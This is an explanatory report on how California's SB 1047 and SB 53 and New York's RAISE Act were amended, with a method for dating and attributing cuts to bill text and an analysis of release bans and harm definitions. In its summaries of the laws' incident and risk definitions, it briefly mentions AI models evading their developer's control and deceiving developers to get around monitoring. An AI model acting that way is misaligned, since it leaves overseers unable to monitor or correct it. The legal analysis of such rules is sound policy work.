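# What Was Cut from Frontier AI Bills before They Became Law: California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

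## The bills, and what makes a provision binding

Frontier AI bills regulate the companies behind the most powerful artificial intelligence models to prevent disasters on the scale of a mass-casualty attack. The California and New York legislatures have passed three: California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in 2025. SB 1047 never became law. The other two did, though New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. Over those two years, the states dropped most of the rules that would have forced developers to build or release their models differently, and kept most of the rules about publishing and reporting.

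Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it on May 21 and the Assembly on August 28, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and then convened an expert panel, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener intended SB 53 to turn those recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

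In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Assembly version of the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and the legislature approved the bill on June 12. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after agreeing with lawmakers on a second bill that would replace most of its content, and she signed the second bill on March 27, 2026. New York calls each version of a bill a print and gives it a letter. In this report, "the passed RAISE Act" means Print B, the version the legislature approved in June 2025, and "the amended RAISE Act" means the replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

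### Which models, and which developers

All of these texts require that a frontier model, which SB 1047 calls a "covered model", took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual additions, multiplications and the like) to train. Their further conditions differ, and can be found in the final text of SB 1047 in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024); the copy of print B in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation; the signed SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025); and the New York replacement bill from the New York State Senate (2026).

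| Text | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute; or a fine-tuned frontier model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Whoever carries out that training or fine-tuning |
| Passed RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute; or a model distilled from a frontier model for over $5 million | "Large developer": has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models |
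| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; no cost condition | "Frontier developer": has trained or begun training such a model. "Large frontier developer": also had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, affiliates included |
| Amended RAISE Act | As in SB 53, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York | As in SB 53 |

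Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on additional data, and distillation means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also cover only foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. In practice this excludes few models, since a developer is unlikely to use 10^26 operations to train a narrow tool.

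The move from a cost condition to a revenue condition matters more. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it (print B), a start-up that spent $150 million training a single model would have been a large developer even with no revenue. Under the two enacted laws, the same start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to write a frontier AI framework, the risk-management document at the centre of both laws. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and neither SB 1047 nor print B would have covered them. Under the enacted laws, a company that trains such a model and has revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer however little the training cost.

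SB 53's revenue threshold was $100 million until amendments of September 5, 2025 raised it to $500 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York then copied the higher figure. Its rewrite added the revenue test and removed the cost test. Print B already contained the compute threshold of 10^26, although a summary on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) lists it among the rewrite's additions.

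### Binding provisions and disclosure duties

A binding provision requires or forbids conduct in building or releasing a model, while a disclosure duty requires a developer to publish a document or report an event. The plainest example of a binding provision is the release ban in the RAISE Act as passed, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing what would be a crime if a human did it. SB 1047 had a similar ban with a different definition of the harm.

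SB 53's transparency report is an example of a disclosure duty. Before or when it releases a model, a frontier developer must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

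The difference matters when, for example, a company finds in testing that its new model gives expert help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards fail to stop this. Under SB 53, the company can satisfy the transparency rule by publishing an accurate summary of the finding, and that rule does not stop it from releasing the model the same day. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, the same finding would have been evidence that the release was illegal. Disclosure may still have an effect without legal compulsion. In SB 53's findings, the legislature expects publicity to strengthen accountability and competition, and a company may well hold back a model rather than publish an alarming report about it.

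Headings and phrasing are poor guides to what kind of rule a provision is. Print B's section titled "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use" contained both the release ban and a duty to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers could not have met either requirement with paperwork alone. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, called the bill "primarily a transparency bill" a few days after it passed. That was fair by number of clauses, since most of the section concerned written protocols, record-keeping and incident reports.

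The amended RAISE Act has a clause that is worded as a ban but works as a disclosure duty with a licence-like penalty. It provides that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The company has to file its names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a developer of a very dangerous model can meet the condition as easily as anyone else. SB 53's rule against punishing whistleblowers does govern conduct, but conduct toward employees, so it falls outside both categories.

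### The framework a developer writes for itself

One obligation in both enacted laws combines disclosure and conduct. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Publishing the framework is disclosure, while implementing and complying with it are conduct, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company fails to follow its own framework. The statute lists ten topics and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each, but the company decides what those approaches are. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

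SB 1047 also would have bound developers to a document they wrote themselves, called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify protections that, if carried out, would meet the developer's legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. It had to be detailed enough for a third party to tell whether the company was following it, and senior staff had to make sure it was implemented as written. A judge deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models, so a weak protocol would itself have been a legal problem. Print B set a looser standard, but the standard still came from the law rather than the company. It required "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard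 of either kind.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not limit what the change may be. A company can therefore amend an inconvenient commitment and then do what the original version ruled out, without a violation, as long as it publishes its justification in time. Companies also have an incentive to write vague commitments, because those are harder to breach.

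The arrangement still has some force. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets the state enforce those promises for as long as they stand. This may bind a company with a demanding framework more tightly than a general standard would. If a company promises not to release a model above a stated capability level without stated safeguards, a prosecutor has something specific to prove, whereas a case about "unreasonable risk" is likely to become a dispute between experts. The law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. How tightly the mixed case binds a company therefore depends on the text of its framework, and a drafter who wants a guaranteed minimum has to write it into the statute.

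New York's version differs from California's by a few words. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck suggests that "handles" may modestly signal a greater expectation that the company puts its processes into practice, though she thinks the difference may not be substantive. She also notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test.

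### What the two enacted laws require

Both laws focus on catastrophic risk and define it identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

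The framework is the first of three main duties and applies only to large frontier developers. It must cover, among other topics, the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its mitigations, its review of those mitigations before release or extensive internal use, its use of third-party assessors, and its security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). The company must review the framework every year.

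Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, and large ones must add risk summaries to it. Companies may include the report in the model cards or system cards they already publish. Large frontier developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

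The third duty is to report incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Print B had a broader definition, under which theft or escape of weights was reportable as soon as it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. In California, the Assembly committee lists the same narrowing, to incidents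 that result in harm, among the changes that SB 53's author made to meet opposition.

The law firm Cooley finds in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that New York's text closely tracks California's. New York mainly adds the filing requirement, a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, and the new office's power to make rules, including further reporting requirements. Only California has protections specifically for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

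### Where text can be cut

In both states, a bill can lose text in committee, on the floor of either house, or at the governor's desk. New York's governor has an additional way to change a bill after it passes.

A committee often passes a bill only with changes, which the sponsor accepts to keep it moving. SB 1047 was amended soon after each of three Assembly committee reports. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) dates the reports to June 19, July 2 and August 15, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions on June 20, July 3 and August 19. Another version followed on August 22 with no committee report in between, which suggests that the Assembly amended the bill on the floor, six days before the vote. In New York, the heading of the RAISE Act's Print B shows that the Assembly committee on science and technology, and later the one on codes, each released the bill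 for amendment and took it back as a new print.

Late amendments can change a bill substantially. The Assembly privacy committee had already passed SB 53 by 10–0 when the amendments of September 5, 2025 removed, among many other things, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee heard the bill again on September 11. Because the Assembly had amended a Senate bill, the Senate then had to vote on the changes, a step California calls concurrence. At this stage, a house can accept or reject the other house's text but cannot rewrite it. The Senate concurred on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

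California's governor cannot strike one provision from a policy bill and sign the rest, so the veto of SB 1047 blocked its uncontroversial parts along with contested ones such as the release ban. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 received 48 Assembly votes, according to FastDemocracy, six short of the 54 needed for an override in that chamber.

New York has an additional stage, the chapter amendment, which is a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed. According to MultiState, the legislature by custom does not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, and for a contentious bill she can wait until the end of the year while she negotiates. If she and the sponsors agree on changes, she signs the original and the legislature then passes the changes separately. Governor Hochul has done this with roughly one in seven of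 the bills sent to her. She had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless its whole text was replaced with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the resulting bill on January 28, 2026 and the Assembly on March 11. Legislators did vote on the cuts, but the governor and the sponsors had settled the terms before the bill existed.

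No law obliges the legislature to keep its side of such a bargain, though MultiState knows of no legislature that has broken one. A smaller risk is that the original bill takes effect before its replacement is signed. Print B was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, so on a literal reading of the two texts, New York had a release ban for eight days.

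## How to establish what was cut, when and by whom

Different people control a bill's text at each stage, so a mistake about when a clause was cut usually leads to a mistake about who cut it. This has already happened with the RAISE Act. Some published summaries say the 2026 rewrite, which Governor Hochul negotiated, removed a yearly audit in which an independent third party would check whether a developer complied with its duties. Others report that the legislature dropped the audit before it voted in June 2025.

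Comparing every version of a bill clause by clause shows what was cut and at which stage. This should be done before looking for who asked for the change, because the date of a cut can rule people out, while almost anyone who lobbied on the bill will have a plausible motive.

### Collecting and comparing the texts

The RAISE Act went through four texts. According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), a page on a site that compiles legislative records, the Senate received the original on March 27, 2025, and reprinted it as print A on June 3 and print B on June 9. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists print A of the Assembly's companion bill on May 16, more than two weeks before the Senate's, and print B also on June 9. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the fourth text, the chapter amendment, as S 8828 on January 8, 2026.

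Official prints carry their number at the top of each page ("S. 6953--B"), which is worth checking first. Stored copies of the New York State Senate's public page for the bill show print A, not the text that passed, as does a copy from the Senate address that is supposed to hold the original version. The text that passed is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which has "--B" in its heading, and the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the same provisions. At least one news update, *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025), wrongly names S 6953A as the bill that the Senate approved on June 12.

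The markup in New York bills compares them with existing law, not with the previous print, so it does not show what was cut between prints. According to a note on the first page of each print, underscored text is new and bracketed text is old law to be omitted. The whole RAISE article was new in 2025, so print B marks all of it as new and does not show deleted clauses. The chapter amendment does not show individual cuts either, because it repeals the entire article and adds a new one, bracketing only the old effective date. Finding the cuts requires comparing the texts side by side. This is easier in California, where amended bills show insertions and deletions against the previous version.

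Comparing each version of a bill with the next reveals changes that a comparison of the first and last can miss. The New York State Senate's original print of the RAISE Act required developers to send their safety protocols to the attorney general. Print A replaced the attorney general with the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and print B required developers to send them to both. Someone who compared only the original with print B would conclude that lawmakers had just added an agency. Print A also changed the maximum penalties from 5% of the developer's compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones to $10 million and $30 million.

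Definitions need as much attention as the clauses that use them. The release ban's wording is identical in all three prints from 2025, but print B narrowed the ban by rewriting the definition of critical harm. Under print A, a harm that someone else inflicted counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Under print B, it counted only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it.

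Section numbers can show which version of a bill a summary describes, because when lawmakers delete a subdivision, the later ones move up. The duty to report safety incidents is § 1421(6) in the original, § 1421(5) in print A and § 1421(4) in print B. It is also a good sign when a summary names its print. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's note from July 2025, cites "SB6953B" and gives print B's definition of a large developer. Machine-written summaries are riskier. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) has an AI-generated one that describes frontier models as those above 10^26 operations "or" above $100 million in cost. The bill requires both for a model trained in the ordinary way, so the error makes its scope look much wider than it was.

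### Fixing the stage

A clause was cut sometime between the last version that contains it and the first version that lacks it. The log of legislative actions shows who had the bill during that time. For the RAISE Act, the Assembly's science and technology committee sent print A to the codes committee on May 29, and the codes committee had the bill when it became print B on June 9. On June 12 the Senate passed S 6953-B, and the Assembly substituted it for its own identical bill and passed it the same day.

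That substitution can mislead anyone who tracks the bill by its Assembly number, A 6453. Open States lists no votes under that number, because the Assembly voted on the Senate bill. The legislature delivered the Senate bill, S 6953-B, to Hochul on December 9, and it became chapter 699 of the year's laws, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025), an entry in a bill-tracking database.

In New York, Hochul signed print B unchanged, so differences between the original and print B are the legislature's, and differences between print B and S 8828 come from the agreement that Hochul and the sponsors reached in December. This method does not work in California, which has no customary second bill. If a California governor wants a change as a condition of signing, the sponsor normally has to make it before the final vote, so it looks like any other legislative amendment. A cut made to SB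 53 in September 2025 could therefore reflect what Newsom wanted, what companies wanted or what Wiener thought he needed for votes, and the date alone does not show which.

### Ranking the evidence for who asked

Bill text rarely records who wanted a change. Other sources may, but they differ a good deal in reliability. From strongest to weakest:

1. Bill text. It settles what changed and between which dates, and it overrides any summary. Occasionally it also settles a dispute about the history. The chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the article "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B", which confirms that print B is what became law.
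2. Committee analyses. Legislative staff write these for members who are about to vote, and in California the staff may explain why an author accepted an amendment. The Assembly privacy committee's remark that Wiener narrowed SB 53's incident definition to meet opposition is good evidence of motive, although "opposition" covers many organisations.
3. Statements by a sponsor or governor. These people know why the text changed, but they also have an interest in how the story sounds. Hochul signed the RAISE Act with an approval memo that, as Cooley describes it, raised concerns and made her signature conditional on amendments. That is strong evidence that she wanted changes. A press release from Gounardes on the same day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), celebrates a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". It does not connect the lobbying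 to the loss of any particular clause.
4. Letters and lobbying filings. A dated letter that asks for the deletion of a named clause proves that its writer wanted the deletion. Whether the sponsor acted on that letter is another matter, especially if several groups asked for the same thing. Filings usually give less, since a company can report lobbying on a bill without reporting which clauses it objected to.
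5. Reports from unnamed sources. Hochul's reported veto threat belongs here. Such reports are often the only account of private talks, and a later document can support them, as the text of the chapter amendment does in this case.
6. Inference from timing. An amendment that follows a company's complaint by a week may have a different cause. Timing is much better for clearing people than for accusing them, because a demand made in December cannot have removed a clause in June.

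The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. The dates of the objection and the cut are enough to show that lawmakers cut a clause after companies objected. To show that they cut it because companies objected, a researcher needs that reason stated by someone who took part in the decision or in a document from the time.

### The RAISE Act's outside audit

Accounts of the audit requirement conflicted within days of the vote. On June 16, 2025, Crouse's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported on the technology site eWeek that the bill would require large AI companies to conduct third-party audits. The same week, MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that the audit and a rule against firing employees who flag risks had both been dropped before passage. Gluck, in a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum published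 while the bill awaited Hochul's signature, placed incident reporting at § 1421(4) and noted that the RAISE Act contained no audit requirement. In 2026, Cooley's account matched Crouse's, listing the "dropped audit requirement" among the changes that the chapter amendment made to the law Hochul had signed.

Comparing the bill texts shows that the audit requirement was removed between print A and print B. In the original print and in print A, § 1421(4) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of its compliance. In print B, § 1421(4) is instead the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the word "audit" does not appear in the bill. Searching for "third party" would be misleading, because print B still uses the phrase in three places that do not require a developer to hire anyone: the definition of deploying a model, a requirement to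 record tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and a line in the definition of a safety protocol about enabling the developer "or third party" to comply.

The legislature therefore removed the audit on June 9, 2025, three days before both houses passed the bill. Hochul did not remove it in December, because the bill she received no longer had one. The same comparison dates the removal of the whistleblower section, which was § 1422 in print A. In print B, § 1422 covers violations.

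Cooley's description of the "original" law matches print A. It includes a section protecting employees from retaliation, a test of more than $5 million spent on a single frontier model, and coverage of any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever the cost. Cooley also writes that the safety protocol had to "specify" protections. Print B had removed the employee section and the $5 million test for single models, added a $5 million minimum for distilled models, and changed "specify" to "describe". Cooley can't have used the original print, because the firm gives the penalties as $10 million and $30 million, and that print set them as a percentage of compute cost. A likely explanation is that the firm took its text from a web page still showing print A, though Cooley doesn't identify its copy. Crouse's article has too little detail to trace in this way.

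Even a source that is right about the audit can be wrong elsewhere. Gluck's chart cites print B's section numbers, but its definition of critical harm uses two phrases from the earlier prints: a developer's "creation" of a model, and an AI acting with "limited human intervention". Print B deleted the first and replaced the second with "no meaningful human intervention", which is harder to prove. A drafter who copied the chart's definition would end up with a broader one than the legislature passed.

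There is much less evidence about who wanted the audit removed. MultiState reports that the requirement raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness for developers, but does not name anyone who raised them. The action logs record the amendment without giving a reason or an author. There are some signs that the two houses worked from a shared rewrite. Both reprinted the bill on the same day, and the drafting numbers at the foot of the first pages, LBD00047-14-5 in the Assembly and LBD00047-15-5 in the Senate, are consecutive. Bores and Gounardes had therefore probably agreed on the cut, whoever suggested it. They may have decided late, since the Senate's June 3 print still included the audit.

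This evidence supports saying that lawmakers removed the audit shortly before the vote, amid concerns about its cost. It does not support naming a company, a trade association or the governor's office as the cause. Hochul's staff could have pressed the sponsors privately in early June, but showing that would require separate evidence. The next sources to check are the sponsor's memo and the floor debate transcript, which both have tabs on the New York State Assembly's bill page, *A06453 Summary*. Lobbying filings come after those, along with letters dated before June 9, especially any that reached the codes committee after it received the bill on May 29.

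When the audit requirement was cut matters to anyone using New York as a guide for another state. The sponsors dropped it in the last week before the vote, so Hochul never had to decide on it. Its removal is evidence only of what the sponsors thought they could pass, or wanted to pass, that week, and not of what a governor will refuse to sign.

### The provisions, version by version

The table applies the method to eight provisions. The two California columns show each bill's final text, so "present" means that the final bill contained the provision, even if its wording had changed from earlier versions. In the New York columns, "changed" means that the provision, or a definition it depends on, differs in substance from the version in the column to the left. A dash means that the provision had already been cut in an earlier version.

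| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, print A | RAISE Act, print B (passed and signed) | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Present | Never included | Present | Present | Changed | Cut |
| Shutdown capability | Present | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included |
| Outside audit | Present | Cut | Present | Changed | Cut | – |
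| Liability standard (a general duty to guard against critical harm) | Present | Never included | Present | Present | Changed | Cut |
| Penalties | Present | Present | Present | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Regulator (a state body that receives filings) | Present | Present | Present | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Cloud-customer checks (a cloud provider's duty to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a frontier model) | Present | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included |
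| Whistleblower rules | Present | Present | Present | Changed | Cut | – |

In the New York columns, the RAISE Act starts with six provisions. The legislature cut two of them, the audit and the whistleblower rules, before it voted, and the agreement with Hochul cut two more, the release ban and the liability standard. The penalties and the regulator survived in altered form. The marks do not show how large a change was. "Changed" covers both print B, which kept the same maximum penalties for developers but tied them to the severity of the violation, and the amended law, whose penalties are a tenth as high.

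## Forbidding the release of unreasonably risky models

The release ban would have limited companies more directly than any other binding provision because it could have kept a finished model off the market. Each bill stated the ban in one sentence. In the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, section 22603(c) forbade a developer to release a frontier model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In print B of the RAISE Act, the version the New York legislature passed (reproduced by AGORA), § 1421(2) applied a similar test to large developers. The effect of both bans would have depended on definitions elsewhere in the bills and on words the bills left to the courts to interpret.

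Both bills paired the ban with a duty to put safeguards in place before release. New York's § 1421(1)(e) required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards before deploying a model. SB 1047 required developers to assess beforehand whether the model could cause a critical harm and to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. A company that installed every filter and access control it could think of might have satisfied the safeguards duty, but it still could not have released the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson calls New York's safeguards duty and ban "fundamentally different" from rules about describing risks.

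California's ban started out weaker. Until June 2024, SB 1047 told developers to "refrain from" starting commercial, public or widespread use of a dangerous model. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for members about to vote, that the dictionary defines refraining as keeping oneself from something, especially a passing impulse, so the clause arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model. The committee replaced it with a flat prohibition on releasing models that "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text narrowed this to models that "will" cause or materially enable one. The change matters because a model may be able to help someone build a weapon even if nobody is likely to use it that way.

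### Who judges the risk, and by what standard

Neither bill required a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The developer made the first judgment, and IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the New York bill as making developers responsible for anticipating critical harm. If the attorney general disagreed, she could sue, and a court would decide. A licensing system would reverse this order, and the California committee stressed that SB 1047 did not create one. Without licensing, a company that wrongly considers its model safe can release it at once, and the state then has to notice, collect evidence and go to court. The LessWrong commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* noted, however, that New York could act against inadequate precautions before any critical harm resulted. Under Print B, a court could also have issued an injunction ordering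 a company to withdraw a model.

Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the California bill, calls it "an extremely common legal standard" and explains it, circularly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. In negligence cases, courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing how likely and how serious the harm is against the burden of preventing it.

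If a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 billion accident, the expected loss is $100,000, and a court might accept that risk if the company could avoid it only by abandoning a valuable product. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, and a company that skipped a $1 million safeguard would struggle to defend itself. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and a risk of mass death is not only a matter of money. The bigger difficulty is estimating the probability. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100.

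Section 22606(b) of SB 1047 listed considerations to help judges decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how faithfully it followed its own safety protocol and how rigorously it investigated the risks. But the ban did not mention reasonable care, so the list applied to the safeguards duty and at most indirectly to the ban. An earlier version of the bill would also have had a new state agency propose model jury instructions. Print B had no comparable list. A drafter who expects complaints about vagueness could attach such a list to the ban itself.

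Gluck's chart for the Future of Privacy Forum lists New York's ban under "Strict Liability", which normally means liability without fault. The label fits poorly because a developer would break the rule only by running an unreasonable risk, which is close to a test of fault. But the ban does resemble strict liability in that it has no exception for a company that assessed the risk carefully and honestly but got it wrong.

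### What counts as deploying

Both bans covered a developer's own use of a model as well as its release to customers. Print B defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties for use, modification or copying. It made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. A company that used an unreleased model on its payroll software or computer network would therefore have been deploying it. California widened this part of its ban while narrowing others. According to the committee, the June 2024 version covered commercial or public use, while the final text covered any use not exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

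Small differences in the exceptions could have mattered a great deal. SB 1047 exempted only "reasonable" evaluation, while print B exempted evaluation of any kind. Print B's exception for evaluation extended to "other frontier models", but its exception for development covered only the model in question. Read literally, print B would not have counted using one model to test its successor as deployment, but it would have counted using the same model to write the successor's training code. The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, may not have intended this, but it would have affected any company that uses its models to do AI research.

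The chapter amendment, in the New York State Senate's text, narrows "deploy" to making a model available to a third party, and excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The amended law covers internal use through the frontier AI framework and the confidential risk summaries. Copying § 1421(2) into the amended law would therefore restore only a weaker ban that does not cover internal use. It would also require adding a definition of critical harm, because the amended law no longer has one.

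Publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can download and alter it, counted as release under both bans. SB 1047 also covered "derivatives", including copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The June 2024 committee analysis doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that much further training. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments), begins to change a model's behaviour. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A company could have tested its model thoroughly and still not known what others could make it do with a little more training. The committee's remedy was to let the new state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

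### Which harms count

SB 1047 and print B both used the term "critical harm" but defined it to cover different events. The right-hand column below shows the enacted laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which determines only what companies must describe and report.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, print B | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "Mass casualties" (undefined); for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, alternatively $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
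| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, if the model conducts them or gives precise instructions | No separate category | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | With limited human oversight | With no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
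| Model evading control | No separate category | No separate category | Included |
| Other grave harms of similar severity | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Information available elsewhere | Excluded | No express exclusion | Excluded |

SB 1047's list is the broadest, and its last category, other grave harms, is the easiest to criticize as vague. Print B has clearer numbers and no catch-all, but it leaves a large gap. If a criminal group used a model to plan and carry out a cyberattack and directed the model at every step, the damage would not count as critical harm, even if it reached billions of dollars. It would count only if the group used one of the listed weapons or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention. Print A would also have covered a model acting with limited human intervention.

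Neither version of the New York ban required the harm to come from a single incident. If an AI agent running on its own defrauded 100,000 people of $10,000 each, the $1 billion in losses could amount to a critical harm under print B. Under the enacted laws, a company could argue that each fraud was a separate incident and that none came close to the threshold.

A definition of harm must also account for help that a criminal could have found elsewhere. SB 1047 originally counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee objected that this might exempt the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. Its amendment narrowed the exemption to publicly accessible information, but staff noted that information found online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The final text therefore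 limited the exemption to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) similarly excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

### How close the causal link must be

In most of the disasters these bills describe, a person would use a model to cause the harm, so drafters have to decide how much of that person's act to attribute to the developer. SB 1047 required that the model, and the developer's own conduct, caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the section-by-section summary, judges often apply this as a "but-for" test, asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's activities.

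In the New York State Senate's print A, the clause was looser than that, and in print B it was tighter. Suppose a group follows a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under print A, the deaths count if the developer made them "substantially easier or more likely". Experts could give useful evidence on this, for example by testing how much better people do at the relevant tasks with the model than without it.

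Under print B, the state would have to show all three parts of the narrower clause (substantial factor, probable consequence and preventability). If it failed to show any one of them, the deaths would not count as critical harm.

The word "probable" would likely have caused the most trouble in court. A company with 100 million users can foresee that some of them will try to misuse its model. Its lawyers would argue that mass murder is still not a probable consequence of offering a chatbot. The state would reply that with so many users, at least one attempt is probable. Print B does not specify whether the probability is for a single user or for all users combined.

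A more basic problem is that requiring the harm to be preventable could exempt the most dangerous models, which a ban exists above all to stop. Print B lists alternative design, security measures and safety protocols as means of prevention, but not keeping the model off the market. If no safeguard works for a model, its developer could argue that the harm was not preventable and so does not count. A court might reject this argument by treating the decision not to release as a safety protocol, but adding "or by not deploying the model" to the bill would remove the doubt.

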